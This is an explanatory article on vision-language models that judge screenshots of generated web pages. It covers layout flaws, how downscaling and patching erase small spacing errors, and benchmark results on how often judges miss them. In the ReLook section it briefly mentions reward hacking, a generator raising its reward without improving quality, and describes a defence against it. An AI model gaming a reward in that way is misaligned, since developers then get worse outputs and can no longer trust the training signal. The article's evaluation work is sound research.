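# Vision-Language Model Errors on Interface Layout, Alignment and Spacing

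## Screenshot judges and the flaws they must see

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Developers now use such models as judges to score screenshots of web pages and app screens whose code was written by another model, the generator. In some training set-ups, the judge's score also serves as the reward, the number that training pushes the generator to increase. A judge that overlooks a crooked row of cards misranks pages in an evaluation, and when its score is the reward, training does not discourage the generator from producing crooked rows.

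Screenshot judges must spot layout flaws, which are visible faults in position, spacing, overlap, text setting or colour. For example, a button may sit 4 px lower than its neighbour. A wrong price on a product page is a fault of content, and a button that does nothing is a fault of function.

### From code to screenshot

The text a generator writes is mostly HTML, which lists a page's elements and how they nest, and CSS, which sets how those elements look. *Understand the critical path*, from Google's web.dev guide for developers, describes how the browser turns that text into pixels. The browser builds the DOM (Document Object Model), a tree of page elements, from the HTML, and a second tree, of style rules, from the CSS. It also runs any JavaScript that alters either tree. It then joins the two into a render tree, calculates the size and position of every element (the layout step), paints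 the pixels, and combines the layers where elements overlap.

An element has no definite position until the layout step. After layout, a program can read the element's computed style from the browser, which gives the final values of properties such as font size after every rule has been applied. It can also read the element's bounding box. MDN's *Element*, a page in Mozilla's web documentation, defines this as the smallest rectangle that contains the whole element, including its padding and border, with its edges and size given in pixels.

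A page might have a row of three cards, each 296 px wide, with left edges at x = 24, 344 and 668. The first card ends at 24 + 296 = 320, so the first gap is 24 px. The second ends at 640, so the second gap is 28 px. With even gaps the third card would start at 664, so it is 4 px too far right. Moulder (2010) quoted a definition of the CSS pixel on a mailing list of the W3C, the web's standards body. Under that definition, one pixel corresponds to about 0.26 mm at arm's length, so the card is about a millimetre out of place.

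A browser-automation tool then saves a screenshot. Playwright's *Screenshots* documents a common option, the full-page screenshot, which captures the whole scrollable page in a single image. The judge receives that image, often scaled down.

### Why anyone judges from pixels

A screenshot is useful even when the code is available, because the code often does not contain the sizes. An example in W3C's *CSS Values and Units Module Level 3* sets a section's width to a third of its container, minus margins and borders, without giving a width in pixels. A similar rule could have set the width of the three cards, since a 936 px container, less two 24 px gaps, divided by three, gives 296 px. The stray 4 px might come from a margin rule in another file that happens to match the third card. To notice it in the source, a reader would have to work out the browser's layout by hand.

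Automatic checks on code have the same limitation. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who developed *ReLook* to train web-page generators, point out that unit tests and linters (programs that look for errors in source text) work only on text and cannot detect visual defects. A judge that works from pixels can also assess a screen regardless of how it was built. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), who created *ScreenProof*, a benchmark of faults on phone screens, note that their task applies equally to a web page, a native app or an export from a design tool.

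Another reason to withhold the code is to keep the visual score independent of it. One of the judges in *BoT-GRPO* (2026), a reinforcement-learning method, receives only the user's prompt and the screenshot, so that its score reflects layout, colour and typography alone. Another version supplies the screenshot and the numbered source in a single call and tells the model not to look at the code when scoring, but nothing enforces that instruction. A two-turn version fixes the score before showing the judge the code, and the judge then has to trace each problem to a line.

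In *DesignBench*, a benchmark of front-end coding, however, models editing or repairing a page did consistently better with the code alone than with the image alone, and adding the image to the code helped little (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Repair depends heavily on finding the right lines to change, which favours code, so the result does not show which input is better for noticing a flaw.

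### One page, two pages, or a list of faults

Judges work in roughly three formats, two of which are single-answer grading and pairwise comparison. In single-answer grading, the judge gives one page a number. Xiao and colleagues, for instance, had a model grade repaired pages from 0 to 10, where 0–3 meant a poor repair and 9–10 an excellent one. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two pages written for the same request and picks the better one. *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared both formats against expert labels on 654 pairs of web pages. Every model tested in both formats agreed with the experts more often when it compared the pages directly. GPT-4.1's agreement rose from 61% to 70%, while human experts reached 85%. These results suggest that comparing is easier than grading, but the judgments covered function and code as well as looks, and the models date from 2025,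 so the figures are weak evidence of how well a current judge measures a gap.

People supply the labels for such tests. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) includes 6,858 pairs of generated websites that real users voted on, with ties removed.

The third format is a list of faults. *Proactive Detection of GUI Defects in Multi-Window Scenarios via Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) has its model report a type, a location, the evidence and an explanation for each defect. Sun and colleagues ask for a box around each faulty element, with a short reason. A list is much easier to check than a score. If a judge gives the three-card page 7 out of 10, nobody can tell whether it lost any points because of the third card.

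Screenshot judges also differ in whether they have anything to compare the page with. The evaluation in *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a technical report on two vision-language models, gave the judge a reference screenshot beside the generated page, asked for a similarity score from 0 to 100, and counted 80 or more as a faithful copy. That works when the task is to copy a design. When a user types "build me a booking page", there is no target design, so the judge has to work from the screenshot of the generated page alone, which is called reference-free judging.

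### How a score becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, the generator writes several attempts at the same request, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the better attempts more likely. ReLook, by Li and colleagues, applies this method to web pages. It runs each generated page in a browser without a visible window, takes full-page screenshots at three moments (just after loading, then one and two seconds later), and passes them to a judge with the request and the code. The reward is zero if any required screenshot is invalid, to guard against reward hacking, which means raising the reward without raising the quality it is meant to measure. Very long answers also lose reward.

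Training uses each attempt's score relative to the others. ReLook samples eight attempts per request and subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score. Suppose the eight scores are 60, 62, 64, 66, 66, 68, 70 and 72. The average is 66, so the best attempt gets +6, the worst gets −6, and the two in the middle get 0. ReLook then rescales and caps these differences. Suppose the two middle attempts are identical except that one has the even row of cards and the other has the 4 px error. The judge gave both 66, so training does not favor the even row.

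Such a reward can still improve pages overall. On 100 tasks, five annotators compared a 7-billion-parameter model trained with ReLook against the same model before that training. The majority preferred the trained model on 50 tasks, saw no difference on 30 and preferred the original on 20. This comparison measured overall quality, so the trained model could do well even if the screenshot judge never noticed a 4 px gap.

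Other set-ups make the visual score one term among several. *WebUIProof* (2026), on benchmarking generators of web interfaces, defines the total as

r = α_m · r_metrics + α_v · r_vision + α_u · r_UI agent + r_penalty

where each α is a weight. The vision score runs from 0 to 1 and covers hierarchy, spacing, typography and colour. The UI-agent term is the success rate of a program that clicks through the page and fills in its forms, and the metrics term gives small bonuses for richer code. An uneven gap breaks no form and changes no click, so it can lower this reward only through the vision term.

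### Five kinds of layout flaw

Researchers classified interface faults before they used language models to detect them. *Owl Eyes* (2020) examined screenshots from mobile app testing, found display issues in 4,470 of 10,330 screens, and sorted them into component occlusion, text overlap, missing image, null value and blurred screen. These categories are mostly breakages and do not include misalignment or uneven spacing. In DesignBench, where five PhD students labelled 111 faulty web pages, alignment is the most common issue at 42.2%, followed by crowding (18.7%), occlusion (18.1%) and overflow (11.4%). The two collections differ in source and labelling rules, so comparing them cannot establish a trend, but it does show that a list of breakages omits many of the faults found on web pages.

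Five kinds cover most of the ground.

1. Misalignment: elements that should share a line do not. In one DesignBench page, the titles "Feature 1" and "Feature 2" are out of line with their icons.
2. Uneven spacing: gaps that should match differ, or elements crowd each other. The three cards, with gaps of 24 and 28 px, are the plain case.
3. Overlap and overflow: one element covers another, or content runs out of its container. DesignBench has a "Doctor Name" box that covers part of a portrait frame, and a login form whose line "Don't have an account" runs past the edge.
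4. Small or badly set text: type too small to read comfortably, letters or lines that touch, a word broken in the middle. ScreenProof includes labels with the letter spacing cut by 0.08 em, or 8% of the font size. At 16 px that is about 1.3 px less between one letter and the next.
5. Subtle colour difference: an element's colour is slightly off from that of its siblings, or text is too close in colour to its background. In ScreenProof the change may affect only a thin accent inside a large control. The median such fault alters 2.6% of the pixels in the element's box.

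### Wrong in any design, wrong against its siblings, or a matter of taste

A judge can recognize some of these flaws without context. If the third card started at x = 630, it would cover the last 10 px of the second card, which no sensible designer would want. Sun and colleagues call such flaws general. Text that runs off the screen is another example.

The 4 px error, by contrast, is visible only by comparison. A 28 px gap is fine on its own, but wrong here because the gap beside it is 24 px. Sun and colleagues build much of their benchmark on faults like this, where one element differs from the pattern on the rest of the page. To check that a judge compares sibling elements, they also make pages in which all the siblings change in the same way, which they call hard negatives. For the cards, a hard negative would be a row with two 28 px gaps. A judge that flags that row is reacting to the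 size of a gap without comparing it with the other.

Sibling elements sometimes differ on purpose, as when a pricing page enlarges one plan. Sun and colleagues included 591 intentional differences in their training data, each paired with a faulty counterpart, presumably so that a judge does not learn to treat every difference as a flaw.

Some layout choices, such as whether gaps should be 24 px or 32 px, are matters of taste, with no right answer for a judge to miss. Li, Zheng and colleagues measured how much taste affects human labels by having two experts re-judge 100 pairs of web pages. The experts agreed with each other on 65% of pairs and with the original users' votes on 53%. Excluding ties, the experts' agreement with each other rose to 91%, so much of the disagreement was over whether either page was better at all. With a written checklist for each request, agreement rose to 92% with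 ties included. Preference votes therefore mix flaws with taste, and a judge that disagrees with a vote has not necessarily missed a flaw.

### Counting a judge's errors

A clean page is one with no known flaw. When a judge decides whether each page has a flaw, there are four possible outcomes: a hit (faulty page, flagged), a miss (faulty page, passed), a false alarm (clean page, flagged) and a correct pass (clean page, passed). The measures are calculated from the counts of these outcomes.

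- Recall = hits / (hits + misses), the share of real flaws found.
- False-alarm rate = false alarms / clean pages.
- Precision = hits / (hits + false alarms), the share of flags that are right.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), a single number that is high only when precision and recall both are.

Sun and colleagues tested several judges on 600 Android screenshots from the OwlEye collection, half of which had display issues. They report each judge's accuracy and the share of normal screens it flagged, from which we can calculate the counts. Google's Gemini 4 Argon flagged 28% of the 300 normal screens, or 84, and passed the other 216. Its accuracy of 84% means it judged 504 of the 600 screens correctly, so it correctly flagged 504 − 216 = 288 of the 300 screens with display issues. We can calculate the counts for OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol the same way. Because the published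 percentages are rounded, the counts may be off by a few screens.

| Judge | Hits (of 300) | False alarms (of 300) | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every screen | 300 | 300 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0.67 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 297 | 189 | 99% | 63% | 61% | 0.76 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 288 | 84 | 96% | 28% | 77% | 0.86 |

A rule that flags every screen, shown in the first row, carries no information but still gets an F1 of 0.67 on this test. The judge with an F1 of 0.76 scores only 0.09 higher, and it flags nearly two-thirds of the normal screens.

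Precision also depends on what share of the pages are faulty. Suppose Argon kept the same recall and false-alarm rate on 1,000 pages, of which only 100 had a flaw. It would find 96 of them and raise 252 false alarms, so its precision would drop from 77% to 28%.

A judge can also flag the right page without finding the right flaw. When a judge draws boxes, Sun and colleagues count a box as a hit only if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box is at least 0.5. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the labelled fault is the third card and the judge draws one box around the whole row, from x = 24 to x = 964. If the heights match, the IoU is the card's width divided by the row's, 296 / 940, or about 0.31. That box is a hit at a threshold of 0.3, which Sun and colleagues also report, but at 0.5 it counts as both a miss and a false finding.

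## How screenshots are scaled and split before the model sees them

Before a vision-language model can judge a screenshot, software shrinks the image if it exceeds the provider's limit, cuts it into small squares, turns each square into a list of numbers, and usually merges neighbouring lists. Shrinking can make a 4 px error smaller or fainter, and the later steps leave the error as a minor detail inside one square.

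### Shrinking the image to fit

Providers cap image size because larger images take more computation to process. The cap may apply to the long edge, the total number of pixels, or the number of tokens (the units a language model takes as input). Resizing normally preserves the image's proportions, so every length in the screenshot shrinks by the same factor.

A long page can lose horizontal detail as well as vertical, because its height sets the scale factor for both directions. With a cap of 2,000 px on the long edge, a full-page screenshot 1,440 px wide and 6,000 px tall is scaled by one third to 480 × 2,000 px, even though its width was well under the cap. If the row of three cards is on this page, its gaps of 24 and 28 px shrink to 8 and 9.3 px, and the 4 px error shrinks to about 1.3 px.

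The simplest way to shrink a screenshot by a factor of three is to give each new pixel the average colour of a 3 × 3 block of old ones. A correctly placed third card starts at x = 664 and covers two of the three old columns averaged into new column 221. The misplaced card starts at x = 668 and covers one of the three averaged into column 222. The 4-pixel error therefore becomes a shift of about one pixel and a slightly different shade along the card's edge.

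### From patches to tokens

The software next divides the resized image into a grid of patches. Qwen3-VL, one of Alibaba's openly downloadable models, uses patches of 16 × 16 px, each containing 768 numbers (three colour values per pixel). A neural network called the vision encoder turns each patch's numbers into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers that represents the patch and its surroundings. *Counting Circuits* (2026), a study of how such models count objects, compares the encoder to a tokenizer because it converts an image into a sequence of vectors that the language model can process alongside text.

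Developers rarely train the encoder from scratch for this purpose. According to *SigLIP 2* (2025), which introduced a widely used encoder, the common approach is to join a trained encoder to a trained language model and then train them on tasks that mix images and text. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes this approach, starting with SigLIP 2 and training it further on images of varying size.

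Qwen3-VL then merges each 2 × 2 block of patch vectors into one token. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) explains the same step for the previous generation: the model joins four neighbouring vectors end to end and passes them through a small two-layer network, which shortens the sequence that the language model has to process. In Qwen3-VL, one token therefore covers 32 × 32 px, and an image of height H and width W produces

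tokens = H × W / (16 × 16 × 4).

*VTCBench* (2025), a benchmark of reading long text from images, calculates that an 896 × 896 px image becomes 784 tokens in Qwen3-VL and 1,024 in Qwen2.5-VL, which uses 14 px patches. Each Qwen3-VL token therefore covers about 31% more area.

Since Qwen2-VL, Qwen's vision-language models have let the number of tokens vary with image size, according to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026). Google's open Gemma 3 models use a fixed image size instead. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), they divide an 896 × 896 px image into 4,096 patches and average these down to 256 tokens, so each token covers 56 × 56 px. If software squeezed the long page into that square, a 4 px vertical offset would shrink to 0.6 px.

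A small offset can survive merging, because a vector has room to represent where an edge falls within its square. The number of pixels a trained model receives does not by itself determine whether it retains that information.

### Documented limits in 2026

Anthropic's *Vision* (November 2026 version) gives a patch size of 28 × 28 px and counts each patch as one token. Claude 4.7 and later models accept images of up to 2,576 px on the long edge and 4,784 tokens, while other Claude models accept up to 1,568 px and 1,568 tokens. According to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, also from November, the software shrinks the image to the largest size that meets both limits, then pads the right and bottom edges to a multiple of 28 px. The token limit determines the size of most screenshots, but the edge limit applies first for elongated images, such as long pages. Developers can also request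 an error message instead of having the image shrunk without notice.

OpenAI's October 2026 documentation gives a patch size of 32 × 32 px and describes levels of detail that the developer can choose. By default, gpt-6-astra keeps an image's original size unless a side exceeds 65,535 px, and the service rejects any image that needs more than 30,000 patches. The long page needs 45 × 188 = 8,460 patches, so it keeps its original size. The "high" setting preserves less detail than the default, and with it the same model shrinks the page to fit 2,500 patches. The gpt-5.6 models have the same default, but at "high" they also limit the long edge to 2,048 px. For gpt-5.4, "high" is the default.

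Google's *Media resolution*, from October 2026, gives only approximate token counts for Gemini 3 and 4 (1,120 per image by default and 2,240 at the highest setting), with no patch size or pixel limit. On the long page, 1,120 tokens average one per 7,714 pixels, or a square about 88 px on each side. This average doesn't show how far the software shrinks the image first.

Alibaba Cloud's *Visual understanding models*, updated in April 2026, gives a limit of 16 million pixels for most of the Qwen models it hosts. An image uses one token per 32 × 32 px, plus two extra. Keras' *Qwen3_5ImageConverter*, an undated software library page, gives nearly the same default, 16,777,216 pixels, for the open Qwen3.5 models. Whoever runs an open model can change this default. An undated configuration file on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, lists two caps for the Qwen3-VL image processor, 16,777,216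 and 1,310,720 pixels. If the smaller cap took effect, the long page would shrink to about 561 × 2,337 px and the 4 px error to 1.6 px.

Applying the documented rules to the 1,440 × 6,000 px page gives these results:

| Model and setting | Date of limits | Square per token or patch | Page becomes | 4 px becomes | Share of the square's side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.7 and later | Nov 2026 | 28 px | 618 × 2,576 | 1.7 px | 6% |
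| Other Claude models | Nov 2026 | 28 px | 376 × 1,568 | 1.0 px | 4% |
| gpt-6-astra, default | Oct 2026 | 32 px | unchanged | 4 px | 12.5% |
| gpt-6-astra, "high" | Oct 2026 | 32 px | about 768 × 3,200 | 2.1 px | 7% |
| gpt-5.6-sol, "high" | Oct 2026 | 32 px | about 492 × 2,048 | 1.4 px | 4% |
| Qwen on Alibaba Cloud | Apr 2026 | 32 px | nearly unchanged | 4 px | 12.5% |

The round-number example, with its 2,000 px cap, falls within this range because 1.3 px is just under 5% of the side of a 28 px patch. The size of the error can thus differ almost fourfold between two judges given the same file. It can also differ within one model, as changing gpt-6-astra from its default to "high" nearly halves the error's size.

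These limits have also risen, which affects how to read older tests. In October 2025, Anthropic documented a single limit of 1,568 px and roughly 1,600 tokens. GPT-4.1, one of the judges in *WebDevJudge*, belongs to an older group of OpenAI models. These models fit an image within 2,048 × 2,048 px, reduce its shorter side to 768 px if it is longer than that, and cover the result with 512 px tiles. GPT-4.1 would receive the long page at about 491 × 2,048 px.

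### What shrinking can and cannot erase

Thin lines are the first details to fade when a screenshot is scaled down. Suppose a card has a 1 px grey border with a brightness of 220 on a white background of 255. When the page shrinks to a third, the border's pixels are averaged with two white neighbours, which gives (220 + 255 + 255) / 3, or about 243. The contrast with the background falls from 35 to 12, which can make a pale border barely distinguishable from white.

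Small text loses its shape when a screenshot is shrunk. At one third of the original size, 12 px type becomes 4 px type, and most lower-case letters are only about 2 px tall. The 1.3 px cut in letter spacing from ScreenProof becomes 0.4 px. Two buttons 2 px apart end up less than a pixel apart and may appear to touch, so shrinking could also make a correct page look faulty.

Large faults remain after a screenshot is shrunk. At a third of the original width and height, a 90 px overlap between two cards is still 30 px, and a paragraph that runs off the screen still runs off it. A wrong background colour on a large panel also remains, because averaging nine identical pixels gives the same colour. Shrinking can hide a colour fault only if it is confined to a thin accent or outline.

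Shrinking the screenshot also preserves the layout's proportions. The wider gap between the cards is 17% larger than the narrower one both before and after, but the judge has fewer pixels from which to measure the difference.

Providers warn developers about some of these losses. Anthropic notes that resizing can make text less legible. OpenAI's *Getting the Most out of GPT-5.4 for Vision and Document Understanding* recommends the "original" setting for screenshots and tiny labels, because small visual signals often get lost. *Choosing the Optimal Image Input Detail Level in LLMs*, a test by OpenRouter, which sells access to models, gives some evidence that lower detail reduces accuracy. On 1,730 exam-style questions supplied as images, gpt-5.5 scored 65.2% at low detail, where the image has to fit within 512 × 512 px, and 79.0% at its default. Gemini 3.5 Flash gained only about two points,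 from 77.9% to 80.1%. OpenRouter ran each setting once, and the questions were not about layout, so the result supports the general concern but doesn't measure how often models miss gaps.

### When the screenshot needs no reduction

A 1,280 × 800 px screenshot, about one laptop screen, fits within all the pixel and token limits in the table, so the 4 px error stays at 4 px. Claude splits the screenshot into 46 × 29 = 1,334 patches, each 28 px wide, after adding a few pixels of padding. OpenAI's models split it into 40 × 25 = 1,000 patches, each 32 px wide. The error is 14% of the width of a Claude patch and 12.5% of the width of an OpenAI patch.

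Even in a full-size screenshot, the model has to work out the error from where the edges fall within patches. Suppose the row of cards is on this screenshot and the patches are 28 px wide. The first card's left edge is 24 px into its patch, the second card's is 8 px in, and the misplaced third card's is 24 px in instead of the correct 20. These offsets would differ even in a perfect row, because the cards' spacing is not a multiple of 28. To find the third card's position, the model has to combine the patch's place in the grid with the edge's place in the patch: 23 × 28 + 24 = 668. It then has to do the same for the neighbouring edges and compare the two gaps. OpenAI lists precise spatial localisation as a weakness of its vision models, separately from small text.

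Tests on screenshots of this size confirm that resolution is only part of the problem. In *DiffSpot*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of 1,280 × 800 px web screenshots that differed in one visual property. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found only 41% of the changes. Google publishes no pixel limit, so its system may have shrunk the screenshots. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 each found about 31%, although their documented rules leave images of this size at full resolution. Their misses must come from how the encoder represents the pixels or how the language model uses the resulting tokens.

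## Measuring sensitivity by injecting CSS flaws

To count what a model misses, researchers need a complete list of what it should find. Zhang and colleagues created this list for DiffSpot, released in May 2026, by changing one CSS property of one element on a web page, rendering the page again, and keeping the record of the edit as the answer key.

They didn't collect real before-and-after screenshots for two reasons. Real pages seldom come in pairs that differ in a single small property, and people who label differences tend to record the ones that are easy to notice and name, so a test made from their labels would have few subtle ones. The place, kind and size of a code edit are known before anyone looks at the page. Sun and colleagues also inject the faults in ScreenProof into clean pages.

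### Making a pair of screenshots

Zhang and colleagues started from lists of two million domains, opened pages in an automated browser, and had a language model rewrite each page as a self-contained HTML file. They kept only the rewrites that looked enough like the originals. Because each file loads no external resources, it renders the same way every time, so any difference between two renderings must come from the CSS edit.

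The edits cover 13 properties. Most use Tailwind, a library of ready-made CSS classes whose values form a scale. One step moves a property to the next value on that scale. An edit might turn a dark blue button pale blue, or give a rounded card square corners.

| Properties | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, spacing, row justification | 3–5 steps | 2 steps | 1 step |
| Colour, opacity, gradient | 3–5 steps | 2 steps | 1 step |
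| Border, corner rounding | 3–5 steps | 2 steps | 1 step |
| Font weight, font size | 3–5 steps | 2 steps | 1 step |
| Letter spacing, line height | ±0.20 em | ±0.12 em | ±0.06 em |
| Text | 5 or more characters | 2–4 characters | 1 character |

Row justification is how a row distributes its items along its length. In 16 px text, the three letter-spacing changes are about 3.2, 1.9 and 1.0 px per letter. ScreenProof's cut of 0.08 em falls between the hard and medium sizes. Tailwind's steps vary in size, and Zhang and colleagues give no pixel values for the position and spacing changes, so the 4 px error in the row of cards can't be placed exactly on their scale.

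### The pixel check

An edit in the code does not always show on the page, because another rule may override it. In *Beyond Pixel Diffs*, Zhang, Le and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 edit web pages and asked people to check the results. The most common failure was an edit that GPT-5.1 had made and described correctly but that did not appear in the screenshots. An edit can also affect more than its target, as when extra padding in one card pushes everything below it down the page.

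DiffSpot guards against both problems with an automatic check. It keeps a pair of screenshots only if all three of these conditions hold:

1. The browser can find the edited element on the rendered page.
2. At least some pixels inside that element's bounding box have changed.
3. No pixel outside the box has changed.

Rounding the corners of the third card passes because only the corners change. Widening the second card by 8 px fails if it pushes the third card to the right.

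The third condition is hard to apply to changes of position. When a card with a visible border moves 4 px to the right, a 4 px strip changes at each side. The left strip lies outside the card's new box, and the right strip lies outside its old one. Zhang and colleagues do not specify which box they use. If they use only one, the position changes that meet the condition would mostly involve elements with invisible edges, such as a line of text inside a wider transparent box. Results for position might then not apply to cards and buttons.

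After further filtering, 20,629 candidates remained. Zhang and colleagues drew 100 for each combination of property and size, which gives 13 × 3 × 100 = 3,900 changed pairs. They added 500 unchanged pairs by rendering the same file twice.

### How many changes the models found

Each of 13 models received both screenshots and an instruction to list every visible difference, or to answer that there was none. The instruction was worded to say only that a change "may have been made", because asserting a change encourages models to invent one. A text-only model, gpt-oss-120b, then compared each answer with the record of the edit. Answers did not need to use CSS terms, so "thicker text" earned credit for a heavier font weight. Three people reviewed 477 of the model's verdicts, and at least two of them agreed with it on 97%, so marking errors cannot explain much of the result.

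The table gives six of the 13 models, with all figures in per cent.

| Model | Overall score | Unchanged pairs passed | All changes | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.2 | 98.4 | 40.7 | 60.5 | 38.9 | 22.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 42.2 | 87.2 | 36.4 | 54.2 | 36.4 | 18.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38.9 | 99.6 | 31.2 | 41.2 | 30.5 | 21.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.3 | 99.6 | 30.5 | 48.8 | 30.5 | 12.2 |
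| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 23.8 | 75.8 | 17.1 | 24.5 | 17.6 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 15.9 | 100.0 | 5.1 | 9.6 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

Every model found less than 23% of the hard changes. Claude Opus 4.7 trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro by 19 points on easy changes but by only one point on hard ones, so a ranking based on large changes would have poorly predicted how the models compared on small ones. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, so the scores in the table may be out of date.

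### Why the unchanged pairs matter

The overall score is the share of all 4,400 pairs that a model got right. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 40.7% of the 3,900 changes, or about 1,587, and passed 98.4% of the 500 unchanged pairs, or 492. That is 2,079 correct answers out of 4,400, or 47.2%.

A program that always answers "no difference" would score 11.4%, getting all 500 unchanged pairs right and missing every real change. Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct did little better. It found only 5.1% of the real changes, and it got every unchanged pair right because it rarely reported any difference.

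GLM-4.6V-Flash had the opposite fault and reported a difference in 24% of the identical pairs. The test penalises imaginary differences only on identical pairs, because a model that names the real change in a changed pair gets full credit no matter how many imaginary ones it also lists.

The mix of pairs also affects the ranking. Kimi K2.5 beats Claude Opus 4.7 overall, 42.2% to 38.9%, because 89% of the pairs contain a change and Kimi finds more of them. If half the pairs were unchanged, Kimi would score (36.4 + 87.2) / 2 = 61.8% and Claude (31.2 + 99.6) / 2 = 65.4%. Claude would take the lead once about 30% of the pairs were unchanged. For choosing a judge for mostly clean pages, the two separate rates are therefore a better guide than the overall score.

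### Some properties are much easier than others

Detection rates differed greatly between properties, and individual models scored high on some of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 87.0% of the changes in row justification, which move whole rows of text. Claude Opus 4.7 found 70.3% of the text changes, which a model can often find by reading both versions, and Kimi K2.5 found 58.3% of the opacity changes. No model found more than 26.7% of the gradient changes, most of which alter the direction in which one colour fades into another. The median model found 13.3% of the changes in corner rounding and only 4.0% of those in line height.

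With 300 pairs per property, sampling error is at most about three percentage points, so gaps of this size are real. The best model also varied by property. By contrast, the subject of the web page mattered little, with average recall across the models ranging from 18.2% on entertainment pages to 25.3% on portfolio pages.

Properties whose edits changed more pixels were not generally easier to detect. Zhang and colleagues plotted the average share of the page that each property's edits altered against its average recall and found a correlation of r = −0.08, where 0 means no linear relation and ±1 a perfect one. Edits to text and position changed few pixels but had high recall, while edits to gradient and line height changed more pixels and had some of the lowest recall. A second measure of visual difference, which used the image-recognition network CLIP, was also nearly uncorrelated with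 recall, at r = +0.06.

This evidence is weaker than it may appear, because the correlation rests on 13 points, one per property. By the usual formula, a 95% interval around −0.08 runs from roughly −0.6 to +0.5, so a moderate relation in either direction is possible. The plot does show that particular properties fall far from their expected places in the order.

Within a property, larger flaws are still easier to find. All 13 models found more of the easy changes than of the hard ones, and both groups contain the same properties in equal numbers. However, pixel count does not predict whether a model will find a wrong corner radius more easily than a wrong line height.

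### A change is not always a flaw

DiffSpot tests whether a model notices a difference, but a judge must also decide whether the result is worse. Shrinking a heading from 24 px to 20 px may leave the page as good as before, and an edit could even move a misplaced card into alignment.

The pixel check also excludes many faults found on real pages. *WebCompass* (2026), a web coding benchmark, includes occlusion, crowding, overlapping text and overflow among its visual defects. A label that spills out of its container paints pixels outside its own box, so it would fail DiffSpot's third condition. Zhang and colleagues excluded such cases because a shift that runs down the page gives the model a coarse clue, so the case no longer tests whether the model can perceive one property. But large collisions are probably easier to notice than a changed corner, so a recall of 40.7% may understate how well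 the same model would detect everyday layout faults.

Some of the hard changes may be too faint for anyone to see, because the second condition accepts any change inside the box, however slight. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many of the changes people could find, so nobody knows how far below human performance 22.7% is.

*Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also injects violations into clean pages, but it keeps a page only if a second model, the teacher, confirms that each violation is present. This filters out invisible edits. It may also filter out visible flaws that the teacher misses, and a test built this way would then overstate the sensitivity of any model with the same blind spots. The pixel check avoids this bias because it does not rely on a model to detect the flaws.

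DiffSpot differs most from reference-free judging in that it supplies a before image. Some edits can't be detected without one. For example, a lone heading at 20 px gives no sign that it used to be 24 px. Other edits can be detected from the page alone, as when one card in a row has square corners and the rest are rounded. For these, DiffSpot's recall is plausibly an upper limit, since a model that misses a change with the correct version beside it is unlikely to find it without that version. This is unproven, however, because comparing two neighbouring cards in one image is a different task from comparing two images.

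### Describing a flaw and lowering the score

DiffSpot gives a model credit only if it names the change, but a judge that supplies a reward has to give the worse page a lower score. A judge might do this without being able to explain why, or it might mention the fault without lowering the score.

Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, measured the second skill with a benchmark called FOCUS, half of which tests judges of generated images. They used an image model to add errors to good pictures, such as a misspelt sign or a shadow pointing towards the light, and human reviewers confirmed that each error deserved a lower score. When judges received only the prompt and one picture, with no scoring criteria, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 46% of the flawed pictures the same score as the originals, and the other three judges did so for 53% to 55%.

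In FOCUS, Khan and colleagues also included images with harmless edits that should not affect the score. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its score on 45% of these images and 54% of the flawed ones, so a change in its score is weak evidence that the image got worse. The difference between the two rates was 9 to 14 points for the other judges.

Judges missed fewer flaws when asked to score each of several named criteria, and fewer still when they compared the original and flawed pictures directly. With named criteria, they missed 33% to 47% of flaws when scoring one picture at a time and 18% to 26% when comparing two. Judges that compared pictures tended to prefer one even when both were equally good. Sometimes, mostly when scoring one picture at a time, judges mentioned an error in their written justification but did not reflect it in the score. Counting those mentions raised the number of detected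 flaws only slightly.

FOCUS contains generated pictures, not screenshots, and most of its errors concern what a picture shows, so its percentages do not apply to spacing errors such as a 4 px gap. It does show that testing how a model describes images cannot replace testing how it scores them. DiffSpot's recall could therefore be higher or lower than the share of the same changes that would change a judge's score.

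### Agreement from other pair tests

*VLM-SubtleBench* (Kim, Lee and Park, 2026) tested whether models could identify subtle differences in photographs, medical scans, aerial images and simple drawn shapes, mostly with multiple-choice questions. People answered 95.5% of a sample of 1,000 questions correctly. The best model, GPT-5-thinking, scored 77.8%, compared with 43.3% for random guessing. On spatial differences, it scored 59.9% and people scored 95%. The models date from 2025, but the test includes a human comparison, which DiffSpot lacks, and shows that models also struggle with subtle differences outside web pages.

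The same benchmark also had models describe the difference in their own words, using a subset of pairs that people had captioned. GPT-5-thinking's answer matched the human caption only 43.0% of the time, down from 77.8% on the multiple-choice questions. The drop suggests that having to describe a difference makes the task harder, though part of it may come from lucky guesses on the multiple-choice questions and from captions that mention a different real difference from the one the model described. The 43.0% is close to DiffSpot's top figure, but the images and marking rules differ too much to compare the two.

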